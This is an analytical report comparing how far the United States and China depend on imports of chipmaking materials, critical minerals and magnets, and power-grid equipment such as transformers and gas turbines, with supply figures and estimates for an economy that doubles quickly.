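Both countries rely on Japan for many of their most advanced chipmaking materials. The United States is unusually strong in some materials, especially helium and very pure quartz, and China makes plenty of neon and most of the simpler chemicals. But neither makes everything an advanced chip needs, and a plant that runs out of one essential material has to stop.

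In the index by Goujon and colleagues, the G7+, which includes Japan, scores 3.7 out of 4 for semiconductor materials, equivalent to about 92% of world supply. China scores 0.2, equivalent to about 5%.

### Why small quantities matter

Advanced plants need acids with no more than about ten parts per trillion of many metals, or one gram in 100,000 tonnes. Even a chemical that passes every purity test may react badly with others in the plant. In 2019, a faulty batch of light-sensitive photoresist ruined so many wafers at a TSMC plant that the company's revenue for the quarter fell by about $550 million. That loss equals about a sixth of the $3.3 billion that the world spent on semiconductor photoresist in 2025.

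Chipmakers therefore qualify each new material separately for every process that uses it. They check its purity, try it on test wafers, then run full batches and count how many chips work. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced plant, so two batches run one after the other take about half a year even if nothing goes wrong. Qualifying an ordinary acid may take only a few months, while an advanced photoresist can take two years.

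Stockpiles can cover some of this delay. Wafers and quartz keep for years, but most photoresists last only six to twelve months in cold storage, and liquid helium starts to boil off after about six weeks in its shipping container.

| Material | Leading foreign suppliers | Made in the United States | Made in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | Japan, about half; Taiwan, Germany, South Korea | Advanced wafers in Texas and Missouri | Mostly for memory and older chips |
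| High-purity quartz | Few | Most of the world's purest | Mainly lower grades |
| Etching and cleaning chemicals | Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Germany | Many, but too little of the purest acids | Most, some at the highest grade |
| Neon | Ukraine, before 2022 | Some | Probably more than any other country |
| Helium | Qatar, Russia, Algeria | More than any other country | A small part of its own need |
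| Blanks for EUV masks | Japan, over 90% | No commercial supply | No commercial supply |
| Photoresist | Japan, about 80% | Some, including new types for EUV | Mostly for older processes |
| Packaging film and glass cloth | Japan, over 90% of the best grades | Almost none | Small quantities |

### Wafers and quartz

Japan's Shin-Etsu and SUMCO make about half of the world's silicon wafers. In 2011, an earthquake stopped a single Shin-Etsu plant that made about a fifth of the world's supply.

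The United States could probably supply its own advanced chip plants with wafers. In 2025, Taiwan's GlobalWafers opened a plant in Sherman, Texas, for 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced plants use. The company eventually wants to make 1.2 million a month there. TSMC's first Arizona plant and enough memory plants to match it would need about 90,000 a month. Hemlock Semiconductor in Michigan is one of the few companies that can purify silicon well enough for advanced chips.

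China has several makers of 300-millimetre wafers. The largest, Eswin, had about 7% of world capacity at the end of 2024. Most of these wafers go into memory and older chips. SMIC probably still prefers Japanese wafers for its 7nm process because small defects in the silicon can ruin a dense circuit.

Any impurity in the quartz crucibles that hold molten silicon can get into the crystal. As Akimitsu points out, quartz is one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust, but very little of it is pure enough for crucibles. Two mining companies near Spruce Pine, North Carolina, supply most of the quartz for the crucibles' inner linings. A hurricane closed both companies' operations in 2024, but wafer makers had enough stock to continue production until the operations reopened.

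China has a large quartz industry but still imports much of the purest grade. Since quartz doesn't spoil, Chinese firms could stockpile several years' supply. They could also use the purest quartz only for the thin inner lining of crucibles, or accept more defects. Losing American quartz would hurt China, but probably much more slowly than losing Japanese photoresist.

### Acids and process gases

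Chip plants use hydrofluoric acid to remove glass-like films, and sulphuric acid with hydrogen peroxide to strip old photoresist. Japanese firms are especially strong in making the purest hydrofluoric acid, although some of their raw material comes from China. Chinese firms now sell several acids at the highest commercial grade. American plants import some of their purest acids, but several Taiwanese suppliers have followed TSMC to Arizona.

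Acids are among the easier materials to replace. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on sales of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea, and by early 2020 the South Korean firm Soulbrain could make a very pure version in large quantities. An American or Chinese company that already made a slightly less pure acid might be able to do something similar.

China is also trying to replace a Japanese gas. Chipmakers use dichlorosilane to coat wafers with thin films of silicon and its compounds, and Japan leads in the ultrapure grade. In September 2026 China began requiring importers of the Japanese gas to pay deposits of up to 99.2%, according to *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against its exports* (Chan and Yamaguchi, 2026). Beijing calls this a provisional response to unfairly low prices. It must think Chinese producers can meet at least part of the demand, though plants that need the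 Japanese gas can still buy it for up to nearly double the price.

Chipmakers use tungsten hexafluoride gas to fill tiny vertical connections with metal. Japanese companies make the gas from tungsten that comes mostly from China. *Do China’s export curbs on tungsten threaten Japan’s AI chip supply chain?* (Ma, 2026) describes how recent shortages have exposed this dependence on China. The United States has a plant in Pennsylvania that makes the gas, but the plant also needs tungsten.

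### Neon, helium and the war in the Gulf

The lasers in DUV scanners run on a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Air-separation plants, often beside steelworks, collect neon as a by-product, so China's huge steel industry gives it an advantage. Ukrainian firms purified about half of the world's chip-grade neon before Russia's invasion in 2022. Chipmakers then found other suppliers and recycled more. A halt in trade would leave the United States short of neon, but recycling would help, and EUV scanners don't use neon-based lasers.

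The United States has a much larger advantage in helium. Chip plants blow helium between a wafer and its holder to carry heat away quickly without reacting with anything. The United States is the world's largest producer, followed by Qatar and Russia, and exports a large part of its output.

The war on Iran that began in February 2026 has severely disrupted the helium market. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, Qatar's main export route, and its strikes damaged Qatari infrastructure. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) puts the loss at about 30% of world supply and reports that other non-reactive gases would cost far more. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them in July. Hsiao (2026), in *China's temporary helium export ban*, interprets the ban as a sign that Beijing expects the shortage to last.

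Taiwan was particularly exposed, since it got nearly 88% of its imports of helium and other rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). By July 2026, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). The United States, which needs photoresist and memory from its allies, therefore also supplies helium that they need.

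The United States also has difficulties with helium. The Energy Department added it to its critical list in October 2026, making more federal finance available to producers (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). The government had finished selling off its helium reserve in Texas two years earlier. But large American users could save a lot of helium by recycling it, which they seldom did as of early 2026 (U.S. Geological Survey, *Helium and Rare Gases*, 2026).

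China makes perhaps 15% of the helium it uses. If chip plants accounted for a fifth of the country's demand and the government gave them all domestic production, they would get three-quarters of what they need, and recycling might make up the rest. Hospitals and other users would get none, though, and the number of chip plants couldn't double many times without new sources of helium.

### Masks and packaging materials

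A photomask is the plate that carries one layer of a circuit's pattern. Intel makes its own masks in the United States, and the American company Photronics makes them for other firms. Chinese companies make masks too, mainly for 28nm and older processes. Blanks, the nearly flawless coated plates from which masks are made, are harder to produce. Japanese companies hold more than 90% of the market for EUV blanks and photoresist, according to Digital Today's *Japan's materials grip strengthens in 2 nanometre era*.

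If mask blanks ran short, plants could keep making existing chips for a long time, because they can use one set of masks for many thousands of wafers. But they couldn't introduce new designs, because an advanced processor needs dozens of new masks.

Packaging plants depend on two more Japanese materials. Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film that separates the layers of wiring in a processor's substrate. Nittobo makes most of the special glass cloth that stops the substrate from warping in the heat. Chinese firms have begun selling substitutes for both. The United States makes almost none of either, so packaging plants in Arizona would still need Japanese film and cloth, or substrates that contain them.

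### EUV photoresist, from oil to chip

A conventional EUV photoresist has four main ingredients. A polymer forms the film, and a photoacid generator releases acid where light hits it. A small amount of base stops the acid from spreading too far. A solvent keeps the mixture liquid until it is on the wafer.

After exposure, the plant bakes the wafer. The acid breaks chemical groups off the polymer, which lets a developer wash away the exposed areas. Each acid molecule can break many groups, so the process needs little light. But if the acid spreads too far, the edges of the lines become rough.

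EUV makes this harder because each photon carries about 14 times as much energy as a DUV photon, so the same dose of energy contains a fourteenth as many photons. They arrive at random. If a spot receives N photons on average, the typical variation is about

1 / √N.

The number of photons hitting a spot would vary by about 2.7% if the average is 1,400 DUV photons, and by 10% if it is 100 EUV photons. Some spots get too little light and leave a broken or merged line. Using more light reduces these defects but slows the scanner.

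Most of the ingredients in photoresist come from petrochemicals, so the supply chain starts with oil. In July 2026 Japan was considering stockpiling naphtha, an oil product used to make many chemicals, because of tensions in the Middle East (Japan Today, *Japan considers stockpiling naphtha*, 2026). A naphtha shortage probably wouldn't stop photoresist production, because the factories need so little that the government could give them priority.

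Specialised Japanese firms, such as Toyo Gosei, turn basic chemicals into photoacid generators and pure polymers. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu then blend these into finished photoresist. The three make nearly 85% of EUV photoresist, according to Tom's Hardware's *JSR builds first Taiwan photoresist plant*, or about 90%, according to Digital Today. Mizuho Bank traces the technology to the American company Kodak in the 1950s and says Tokyo Ohka Kogyo started development in 1962.

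Chipmakers use very little photoresist. If TSMC's first Arizona plant processes 20,000 wafers a month and coats each one 14 times for EUV printing, using two millilitres per coat, it needs 560 litres a month, less than three standard oil drums. Building a factory to produce that much would be easy. The difficulty is in the recipes, which differ between processes and even between layers of the same chip.

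South Korea's experience suggests how long a substitute takes to develop. Japan's 2019 controls also covered EUV photoresist, and the South Korean firm Dongjin Semichem began developing its own. Its product reportedly passed Samsung's reliability tests at the end of 2021 and went into production a year later, for a single layer. The process took about three and a half years, even with Samsung's scanners available for testing. South Korean plants kept running in the meantime because they could still get foreign photoresist.

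The United States might be faster because it has much of the expertise for a newer type, metal-oxide resist. JSR's subsidiary Inpria developed one in Oregon, and Lam Research has a tool that deposits a similar material from gas instead of liquid. A Pennsylvania company, Gelest, can make the tin compounds that metal-oxide resists need. Memory makers reportedly plan to use these resists on selected layers, but Tom's Hardware expects most of TSMC's demand to come several process generations from now. TSMC would still have to qualify the new material for each EUV layer of its 4nm process in Arizona.

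If that took 18 months and the plant had six months of usable photoresist, the plant would make no advanced chips for a year. Intel's 18A lines and Samsung's Texas plant would have the same problem. Plants that use only DUV could continue if they had the right photoresist for their processes.

### Has Japan restricted photoresist sales to China?

Losing EUV photoresist wouldn't reduce China's chip output, since China has no EUV scanners in production. The equivalent risk for China is losing argon fluoride (ArF) photoresist, which SMIC needs for its 7nm chips.

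Chinese firms make over 30% of the country's photoresist for the oldest processes and over 15% of the next grade, krypton fluoride (KrF), according to *日本光刻胶断供传闻被证伪，中国光刻胶国产化进程加速* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Several Chinese firms also sell argon fluoride (ArF) photoresist. The most advanced of them, Nata, had qualified six products by 2025, but its photoresist sales that year were only a little over 20 million yuan, about 0.4% of what China spent on photoresist in 2024.

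In summer 2026 a rumour spread that Japan's four leading suppliers had stopped taking Chinese orders for ArF and EUV photoresist. Huxiu checked Chinese customs data and found that China had imported more than 8,900 tonnes from Japan between January and May, with no sudden fall. The Japanese government had denied an earlier version of the story in December 2025.

The customs figures are not conclusive, because they don't list ArF photoresist separately and it is a small part of the total. 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026), a Taiwanese opinion piece, cites a blogger's claim that Japan now reviews exports of the best grades case by case and that new ArF orders have almost stopped. Slower licensing is possible, but a complete halt is unlikely. According to one version of the rumour, Chinese plants had only a month or two of stock left, yet in September Huawei was bringing forward the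 launch of chips that depend on SMIC.

If all trade stopped, SMIC would probably run out of usable ArF photoresist within a year unless Nata and its competitors could expand their output enormously. Huxiu argues that Japan wouldn't dare cut China off, because Chinese plants buy so much of its photoresist, and that South Korea could fill much of the gap. This is reasonable if only Japan stopped selling, but a complete halt in trade would end South Korean supplies too.

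## Who controls the minerals and magnets?

China refines most of the minerals that go into chips, robots and power equipment, and makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, but it has to import much of the ore. The United States has plenty of ore for several of these materials but few plants that can turn it into metal or magnets.

Mineral supply has four stages. A country first needs a deposit rich enough to mine. Miners then dig up the ore and crush it into a concentrate, refiners extract and purify the useful elements, and manufacturers make products such as wire, magnets and optical fibre.

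A country can mine more rare earths than it uses and still depend on imports if it refines too little. The US Geological Survey's *Mineral Commodity Summaries 2026* estimates that American mines produced 51,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. That was 13% of the world total and almost twice the 27,000 tonnes that American companies used. But American refiners produced only 8,900 tonnes, so the country exported concentrate and imported most of the refined rare earths it needed.

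China has about half of the world's known rare-earth reserves and does about 70% of the mining and 90% of the refining. Goujon and colleagues, citing the International Energy Agency, report that China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 strategic minerals. It also provided about 90% of the growth in world supplies of cobalt, graphite and rare earths after 2020. Refiners have good reason to build there, because Chinese factories account for more than half of world demand for each of those three, as well as for lithium and nickel.

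### What the United States imports

Net import reliance is imports minus exports as a share of consumption, sometimes adjusted for changes in stocks. A reliance of 67% means domestic sources cover the other 33%.

| Material | US net import reliance, 2025 | China's share of world output | Main gap in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare earths, refined | 67% | 69% of mining | Refining and magnet-making |
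| Heavy rare earths, refined | 100% | Nearly all refining | Suitable ore and refining |
| Gallium | 100% | 99% | Recovery from other ores |
| Germanium | Over 50% | 79% | Recovery from zinc ore |
| Natural graphite | 100% | 82% of mining | Mines |
| Tungsten | Over 50% | 79% of mining | Mines |
| Copper, refined | 57% | 48% of refining | Smelters |

The rare-earth figure understates American dependence because it leaves out the magnets inside imported motors, phones and cars.

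The copper figure is probably too high. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Record US copper imports in 2025 far in excess of consumption* (2026) estimates that the United States imported over 700,000 tonnes more than it needed in 2025, probably because traders expected tariffs. Without that excess, import reliance would have been about 48%. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026), a chapter of the USGS review, reports that the country also exported concentrate containing 340,000 tonnes of copper. The United States has only two primary smelters, which turn concentrate into metal. If it could smelt all its concentrate at home, reliance would fall to about 30%.

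Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy finds that Chinese smelters cost less than half as much to run as American and allied ones. It warns that replacing a closed smelter takes years and billions of dollars. If trade stopped, the shortage of American smelters would matter far more than their higher costs.

### Germanium, from zinc ore to optical fibre

Data centres send information between processors as pulses of light in glass fibres. Manufacturers add germanium dioxide to the fibre's core so that light hitting its edge reflects back inside. Goujon and colleagues note that a rack of AI processors can need dozens of times more fibre than an ordinary server rack.

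Germanium occurs in small amounts in some zinc ores and coal, and is produced as a by-product. When a refinery extracts the zinc, most of the germanium stays in the residue. The refinery can dissolve it out and turn it into germanium tetrachloride, a liquid that distillation makes extremely pure. Makers of optical fibre then burn its vapour with a silicon compound. This leaves a fine glass soot, which they melt into a rod and draw into many kilometres of fibre.

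The United States mines germanium and makes products from it, but does not refine it from ore. A mine in Alaska produces zinc concentrate that contains germanium, and a refinery in Canada recovers it. If all trade stopped, that germanium would stay in the concentrate. A company in Oklahoma makes germanium tetrachloride for optical fibre from imported and recycled material. A smelter in Tennessee used to extract some germanium in a crude form for export, but the mine that supplied it suspended operations in November 2023.

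After China restricted exports, the average price of germanium doubled to $4,100 a kilogram in 2025. Fibre makers can afford this, since a kilometre of fibre contains less than a gram. They also have a partial substitute. Some undersea cables have a core of pure silica, with fluorine added to the surrounding glass instead. This has a similar effect but makes the fibre more expensive.

### Dysprosium, from clay to motor

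Neodymium magnets weaken as they heat up, and the motors in robots and electric cars get hot. Magnet makers solve this by adding dysprosium, a heavy rare earth that usually makes up 2–4% of the magnet's weight.

Most dysprosium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Miners pump a salt solution through the clay to wash out the rare earths, which are chemically almost identical. To separate them, refiners mix the dissolved rare earths with an oily liquid that absorbs some slightly more readily than others, and repeat this step hundreds of times. Another plant turns the separated dysprosium oxide into metal.

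The magnet maker melts dysprosium with neodymium, iron and boron, then grinds the alloy into a fine powder. A press compacts the powder in a strong magnetic field, which lines up the grains, and a furnace fuses them into a solid block. The motor maker fixes pieces of the block to the rotor, the part that turns.

A humanoid robot with 3 kilograms of magnets containing 3% dysprosium would need 90 grams of dysprosium, so a million of them would need 90 tonnes. The United States imported only about 100 tonnes of all heavy rare earths in 2025. At that year's Chinese export price, the dysprosium would add about $25 to the cost of each robot, so even a large price rise would be affordable.

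*Rare Earths (Heavy)* (Johnston, 2026), another chapter of the USGS review, reports that at least five American companies were developing commercial-scale processing of heavy rare earths in 2025, but none sustained production at that scale. The US government lent $150 million for a separation plant at Mountain Pass, California, the country's only large rare-earth mine, and $80 million to a recycler in Indiana. The ore at Mountain Pass contains very little dysprosium, so the new plant will need old magnets or ore from elsewhere. The government has also approved a $465 million loan to a mine in Brazil whose clay is richer in dysprosium, but a complete halt in trade would cut off that supply.

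### New plants in the United States

MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, has made the most progress with the lighter rare earths. According to Zacks' *MP Sets Production Records in 2025*, the company produced 2,599 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in magnets, in 2025. That was more than double its 2024 output and would be enough for about 7,000 tonnes of magnets. At 3 kilograms per robot, those magnets would supply about 2.3 million humanoids a year if no other product used any.

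The ore from Mountain Pass contains roughly three times as much of the two elements as MP separated, so the company could increase production considerably without a new mine. It may have to do so because analysts expect the mine's output to fall from 51,000 to 48,000 tonnes in 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). The United States is still at an early stage in commercial refining, according to the trade publication Mining Technology.

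Magnet-making limits production further. MP now makes magnets commercially in Fort Worth, Texas, but it designed the factory to produce only about 1,000 tonnes a year at first, enough for 330,000 humanoids. It has announced a larger factory that would raise its capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year, starting in 2028. Americans buy about 16 million cars and light trucks a year. These vehicles alone would need 24,000 tonnes of magnets if each had 1.5 kilograms in its electric motors.

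Gallium, which is used in fast chips, lasers and efficient power electronics, should be an easier problem. American companies used 19 tonnes of it in 2025, about 2% of what China produced. Most gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite ore into alumina, the white powder used to make aluminium. Bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium per tonne. A refinery that recovered a fifth of this could meet the whole American need from 1.9 million tonnes of bauxite, which is less than a large refinery uses in a year. But no American plant has extracted new gallium since 1987. In November 2025, the government awarded $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste.

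A bigger project could supply both gallium and germanium. In December 2025 the South Korean company Korea Zinc announced that it would build a $7.4 billion smelter on the site of the existing one in Tennessee, with production starting in stages from 2029.

Stockpiles could fill the gap until then. In early 2026 the US president announced Project Vault, which USGS (2026) describes as a stockpile focused on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals. Ten years' worth of gallium at current rates of use would cost only about $110 million at 2025 prices, though an economy that doubled every year would use it up in about three years.

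The United States would need new mines for other minerals. One planned in Alaska would produce 175,000 tonnes of graphite concentrate a year, about two and a half times what American companies used in 2025. Plans to mine tungsten, which is used to harden cutting tools and to make wiring inside chips, are less advanced. The United States mined no tungsten in 2025, although the government has funded several projects, including some in Nevada.

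The United States gets much less help from its allies with minerals and magnets than with chipmaking. Canada and Belgium refine germanium, and Australia mined 29,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025. But Australia's main rare-earth company does most of its refining in Malaysia, which is outside the G7+.

### The ores that China imports

China refined 14 million tonnes of copper in 2025 but mined only 1.8 million. Most of the rest came from imported concentrate, and some came from scrap. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) finds that nearly 90% of China's copper smelters have to buy concentrate on the market. Without imports, many of them would soon run out of material to smelt.

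Iron ore is the largest of these imports by weight. China buys more than a billion tonnes a year, mostly from Australia and Brazil, and gets roughly four-fifths of its iron this way. It has plenty of its own ore, but most of it is low-grade. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year. Without imported ore, it could still make perhaps 350 million tonnes from domestic ore and scrap, more than four times what the United States makes. The United States mines enough iron ore for its much smaller steel industry.

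China also has little cobalt or nickel ore. It refines most of the world's cobalt, but about three-quarters of the ore comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo. Congo banned cobalt exports for most of 2025 and then set a quota of 96,600 tonnes for each of the next two years, about a third of what the world had been mining annually. Indonesia produces about 60% of the world's nickel. Chinese companies own many of the Congolese mines and Indonesian smelters, but ownership would not help China much if shipments stopped.

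Even China depends on imports for heavy rare earths. USGS estimates from Chinese trade records that Myanmar mined 22,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2025, down from 27,000 the year before. That is only 6% of world production, but Myanmar's clays are unusually rich in dysprosium and probably supply about half of the heavy rare earths that China refines. China has similar clays but closed many of the mines that worked them because of pollution. It could reopen those mines if it accepted the pollution, so its dependence on imports is partly a choice.

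### Poor deposits or missing plants?

Many of these American shortages come from a lack of processing plants rather than a lack of deposits. The United States mines enough light rare earths and useful amounts of germanium, and with more smelters it could produce far more of its own copper. China has the plants but lacks good deposits of copper, cobalt and nickel.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder argues that poorer deposits would not slow an automated economy much. His estimates assume that the capital needed to mine a tonne of metal rises in proportion to

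1 / ore grade,

because miners must dig and crush twice as much rock if the ore contains half as much metal. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Binder expects miners to be working ore with 0.25% copper by the time the economy is five times its present size, which would double the capital required.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times as large | 10 times as large |
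|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Each number is the multiple by which the mining capital needed per tonne would rise. Dysprosium has the largest increase because it occurs together with other rare earths that few people want. Binder estimates that miners would have to process 50 to 100 tonnes of rare earths for each tonne of dysprosium, and throw much of the rest away. Even so, he finds that realistic increases for all metals would lower the growth rate only from 0.79 to 0.77.

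This finding is reassuring about the first few doublings, but an economy that doubled every year would be ten times as large in just over three years. By then copper ore would contain only about 0.15% copper. Geologists think that below about 0.1%, copper is dispersed through ordinary rock rather than concentrated in separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder accepts that his estimates probably become unreliable around this point.

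Binder also counts the whole world's deposits, while a country without trade would have only its own. China has copper reserves of 41 million tonnes, which would supply its refineries for three years at their present output, or for about a year and a half if output doubled annually. The United States has slightly more, 47 million tonnes, and its factories use far less copper, so its reserves would last about 25 years at the present rate but only four with annual doubling. Reserves include only ore worth mining at today's prices, and both countries have more copper in poorer deposits. Even so, copper would be a geological problem for China almost immediately, and for the United States a few years later.

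### Substitutes and their penalties

If copper ran short, China's best substitute would be aluminium, which is abundant in ordinary clay as well as in bauxite. Most overhead power lines already use it. Motors and transformers wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as copper ones, which is acceptable in a factory or a substation but awkward in a robot's arm. Making aluminium also takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne, so China would need more power stations to make up for the missing copper.

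Cobalt is easier to avoid because lithium iron phosphate batteries, a common type, contain none. Battery makers can replace natural graphite with synthetic graphite made from petroleum coke. Tungsten is harder to replace. Toolmakers can use titanium carbide or ceramics for some cutting tools, but USGS notes that most alternatives only reduce the amount of tungsten needed.

Magnet makers can use less dysprosium by applying it only to the surface of a finished magnet, then heating the magnet so the dysprosium spreads along the edges of the grains, where it is most effective. Motor designers can also add cooling so that the magnet needs less dysprosium. Neither method replaces the neodymium.

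Ferrite magnets, made mostly of iron oxide, need no rare earths. But they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as neodymium magnets of the same size, so a motor with ferrite magnets must be considerably larger to turn with the same force. Induction motors use electric current to magnetise the rotor, so they need no permanent magnets, but this makes them somewhat heavier and less efficient.

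Heavier motors would probably do little harm to growth if the robots still worked. Robots are a small part of the cost of new capacity in Binder's model, so even if weaker magnets made them 50% more expensive, growth would fall from 0.79 to no lower than 0.76. It is less certain that the robots would work well enough, because a heavier motor in a robot's wrist needs a stronger one in the elbow, which needs a stronger one in the shoulder. A country short of neodymium magnets could use ferrite or induction motors in pumps, conveyors and machine tools, and save the strong magnets for robot arms and chipmaking tools.

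## Can each country generate the power and build the equipment to deliver it?

China has more spare electricity than its AI chips could use for years, and it makes nearly everything it needs to generate and deliver more. Its main weakness in energy is oil, most of which it imports. The United States has plenty of oil and gas, but it imports about 80% of its large transformers and most of its solar cells.

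Spare electricity determines how many data centres a country could switch on soon. The country also needs enough domestic fuel to keep its existing power stations and vehicles running without imports. To keep doubling its electricity supply, it needs factories that make generators, solar panels and grid equipment.

### Spare electricity

Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough spare electricity for 280 gigawatts (GW) of data centres, more than twice as much as the United States. They count only power that generators can supply reliably for $80 a megawatt-hour or less, after allowing for normal growth in other demand. They also assume that recent building trends continue and that buyers still face today's backlogs for transformers and turbines. The estimate therefore describes what each country will probably have while trade continues.

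Most of China's surplus would come from its existing coal plants. It has about 1,200 GW of them, and raising their average output from 50% to 73% of capacity would supply the whole 280 GW. China would then burn about a billion more tonnes of coal a year, a fifth of what it mines now, so its mines would have to expand.

The 280 GW would provide much less computing in China than it would with Nvidia's hardware. If Chinese systems need r times as much energy for the same work, the supply is equivalent to

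280 / r

gigawatts of American-equipped data centres. With SemiAnalysis' 2025 ratio of 2.5, which Goujon and colleagues expect to hold roughly until 2030, the result is about 110 GW. They conclude that China could still power as much computing as the United States. If Nvidia's efficiency improved twice as much as Huawei's, the ratio would be 5 and China would have the equivalent of only 56 GW, which probably wouldn't be enough.

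China currently has far too few chips to use this electricity. All the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would draw about 1.8 GW if they needed as much power as those at Horinger. The American share of Nvidia's 2026 output would draw around 14 GW, even with hardware 2.5 times as efficient. This difference helps explain why power has become a bottleneck for American data centres before Chinese ones.

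A halt in trade would relieve some of that pressure, because the United States couldn't finish many accelerators without imported memory. But the country would also need electricity for the smelters, chemical plants and factories required to replace other imports.

### Transformers and switchgear

The table gives a rough picture of what each country makes. The last column shows how long American buyers have recently had to wait.

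| Equipment | United States | China | American delivery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers | About 20% of its need | Enough, with exports | 2.5 years on average |
| Distribution transformers | About 50% of its need | Enough, with exports | 30 weeks in 2025 |
| Switchgear | Many plants | Enough, with exports | 44 weeks in 2025 |
| Large gas turbines | Major producer | Mostly foreign designs | Up to 5 years |
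| Solar cells | About 30% of its need | Over 80% of world output | |
| Battery cells | Growing, with imported materials | About 80% of world output | |
| Vessels for large reactors | None in recent projects | Enough | |

Power companies send electricity over long distances at high voltage because doubling the voltage halves the current and cuts losses in the line to a quarter. One transformer raises the voltage at the power station, and others lower it near the users. Inside each transformer, coils of copper or aluminium surround a core of grain-oriented electrical steel. The crystals in this steel are aligned, so its magnetism can reverse many times a second without wasting much energy.

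The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports that the United States imports about 80% of its large power transformers and half of its distribution transformers, the smaller ones that serve homes and businesses. American factories would have to make about five times as many large transformers and twice as many small ones just to meet present demand without imports.

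Trade with allies greatly improves the United States' access to grid equipment. Mexico provides 34% of American transformer imports by value, and most of the rest come from friendly countries in Asia and Europe. Goujon and colleagues expect Japan and South Korea to make more grid equipment. But the Climate Leadership Council warns that some of these suppliers may depend on Chinese inputs.

Transformer core steel is a particular problem for the United States because only one American company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the grain-oriented kind. China probably makes more than half of the world's supply. Canada couldn't easily help, as Electrifying Canada's *Securing Canada’s Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) lists core steel among the things Canada itself needs from allies. A plant in South Carolina makes an alternative, a thin ribbon of glass-like metal, but manufacturers mainly use it in smaller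 transformers.

American buyers waited about six months for a transformer around 2022, according to *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026). The average wait is now about two and a half years, and analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026) say the largest units can take four. Buyers spend much of this time waiting for a place in a factory's schedule. Demand for the transformers that connect power stations to the grid rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, far faster than manufacturers expanded.

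Delivery times for smaller transformers provide some evidence that factories can catch up with demand. The average fell from more than 100 weeks in 2023 to 30 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, according to EE Power's *Transformer supply chain woes persist as energy demand grows*. Power Magazine reports nearly $1.8 billion of announced investment in new North American transformer factories, though some of that capacity will be in Mexico.

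Yao and Dvorkin (2026) forecast American shortages of transformers, inverters and similar equipment in *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*. They estimated how much equipment the country would need for new power stations, data centres and replacements, then compared the copper, steel and other materials required to make it with what manufacturers could probably get. If electricity demand grows quickly, the country would lack 28.5% of the equipment it needs in 2030, including 14.5% of the transformers. If supplies of materials from less friendly countries also fell by 70%, the transformer shortage would grow to 25%.

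Copper runs short first in this model because it bases equipment makers' share of copper on past use. But a government that prioritized transformers could give their makers more. At 66 tonnes of copper per gigavolt-ampere of capacity, all the transformers needed in 2030 would use about 49,000 tonnes, less than 3% of what American industry consumes.

The forecast is probably too optimistic about a complete halt in trade. Its disruption scenario leaves supplies from allies intact. Yao and Dvorkin also treat steel as one material, about 79% of it American, which hides the much weaker American supply of the steel used in transformer cores. The model also can't show whether there are enough factories to turn the materials into transformers, because manufacturers seldom publish their capacity.

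Grid operators could send more power through their existing transformers by adjusting each one's limit to the temperature instead of using a fixed limit. A transformer can safely carry more power on a cold day. Yao and Dvorkin assume this adjustment would reduce the number of transformers needed by 10%, which would shrink the shortage in 2030 from 14.5% to 5%.

New power stations also need switchgear, which disconnects equipment when something goes wrong. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) found that switchgear takes an average of 44 weeks to deliver in the United States. Companies such as Eaton and Siemens already build it there, so this gap should be easier to fill than the one in large transformers.

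China makes all these products on a large scale. Its manufacturers build transformers for power lines of up to 1,100 kilovolts, a higher voltage than any American line uses, and have had steady domestic orders for two decades.

### Gas turbines

Gas turbines are the strongest part of American power manufacturing. Their blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of the metal, so manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, give it internal cooling channels and coat it with ceramic. Very few companies can do this for the largest turbines. Bloomberg Government's *GE Vernova and Trump Team in Talks on Making More Gas Turbines* (2026) describes America's GE Vernova as one of three global suppliers. The other two are Germany's Siemens Energy and Japan's Mitsubishi.

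GE Vernova expected its gas turbine output to reach 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, and aims for 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030, according to Turbomachinery International (2026). Its orders and reservations total 116 GW, nearly six years of production at the 2026 rate. In July, Martucci (2026) reported in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that the company was taking reservations for 2031. Buyers can't get turbines much sooner from its competitors. World demand has passed 100 GW a year and delivery times have stretched to five years, according to S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026).

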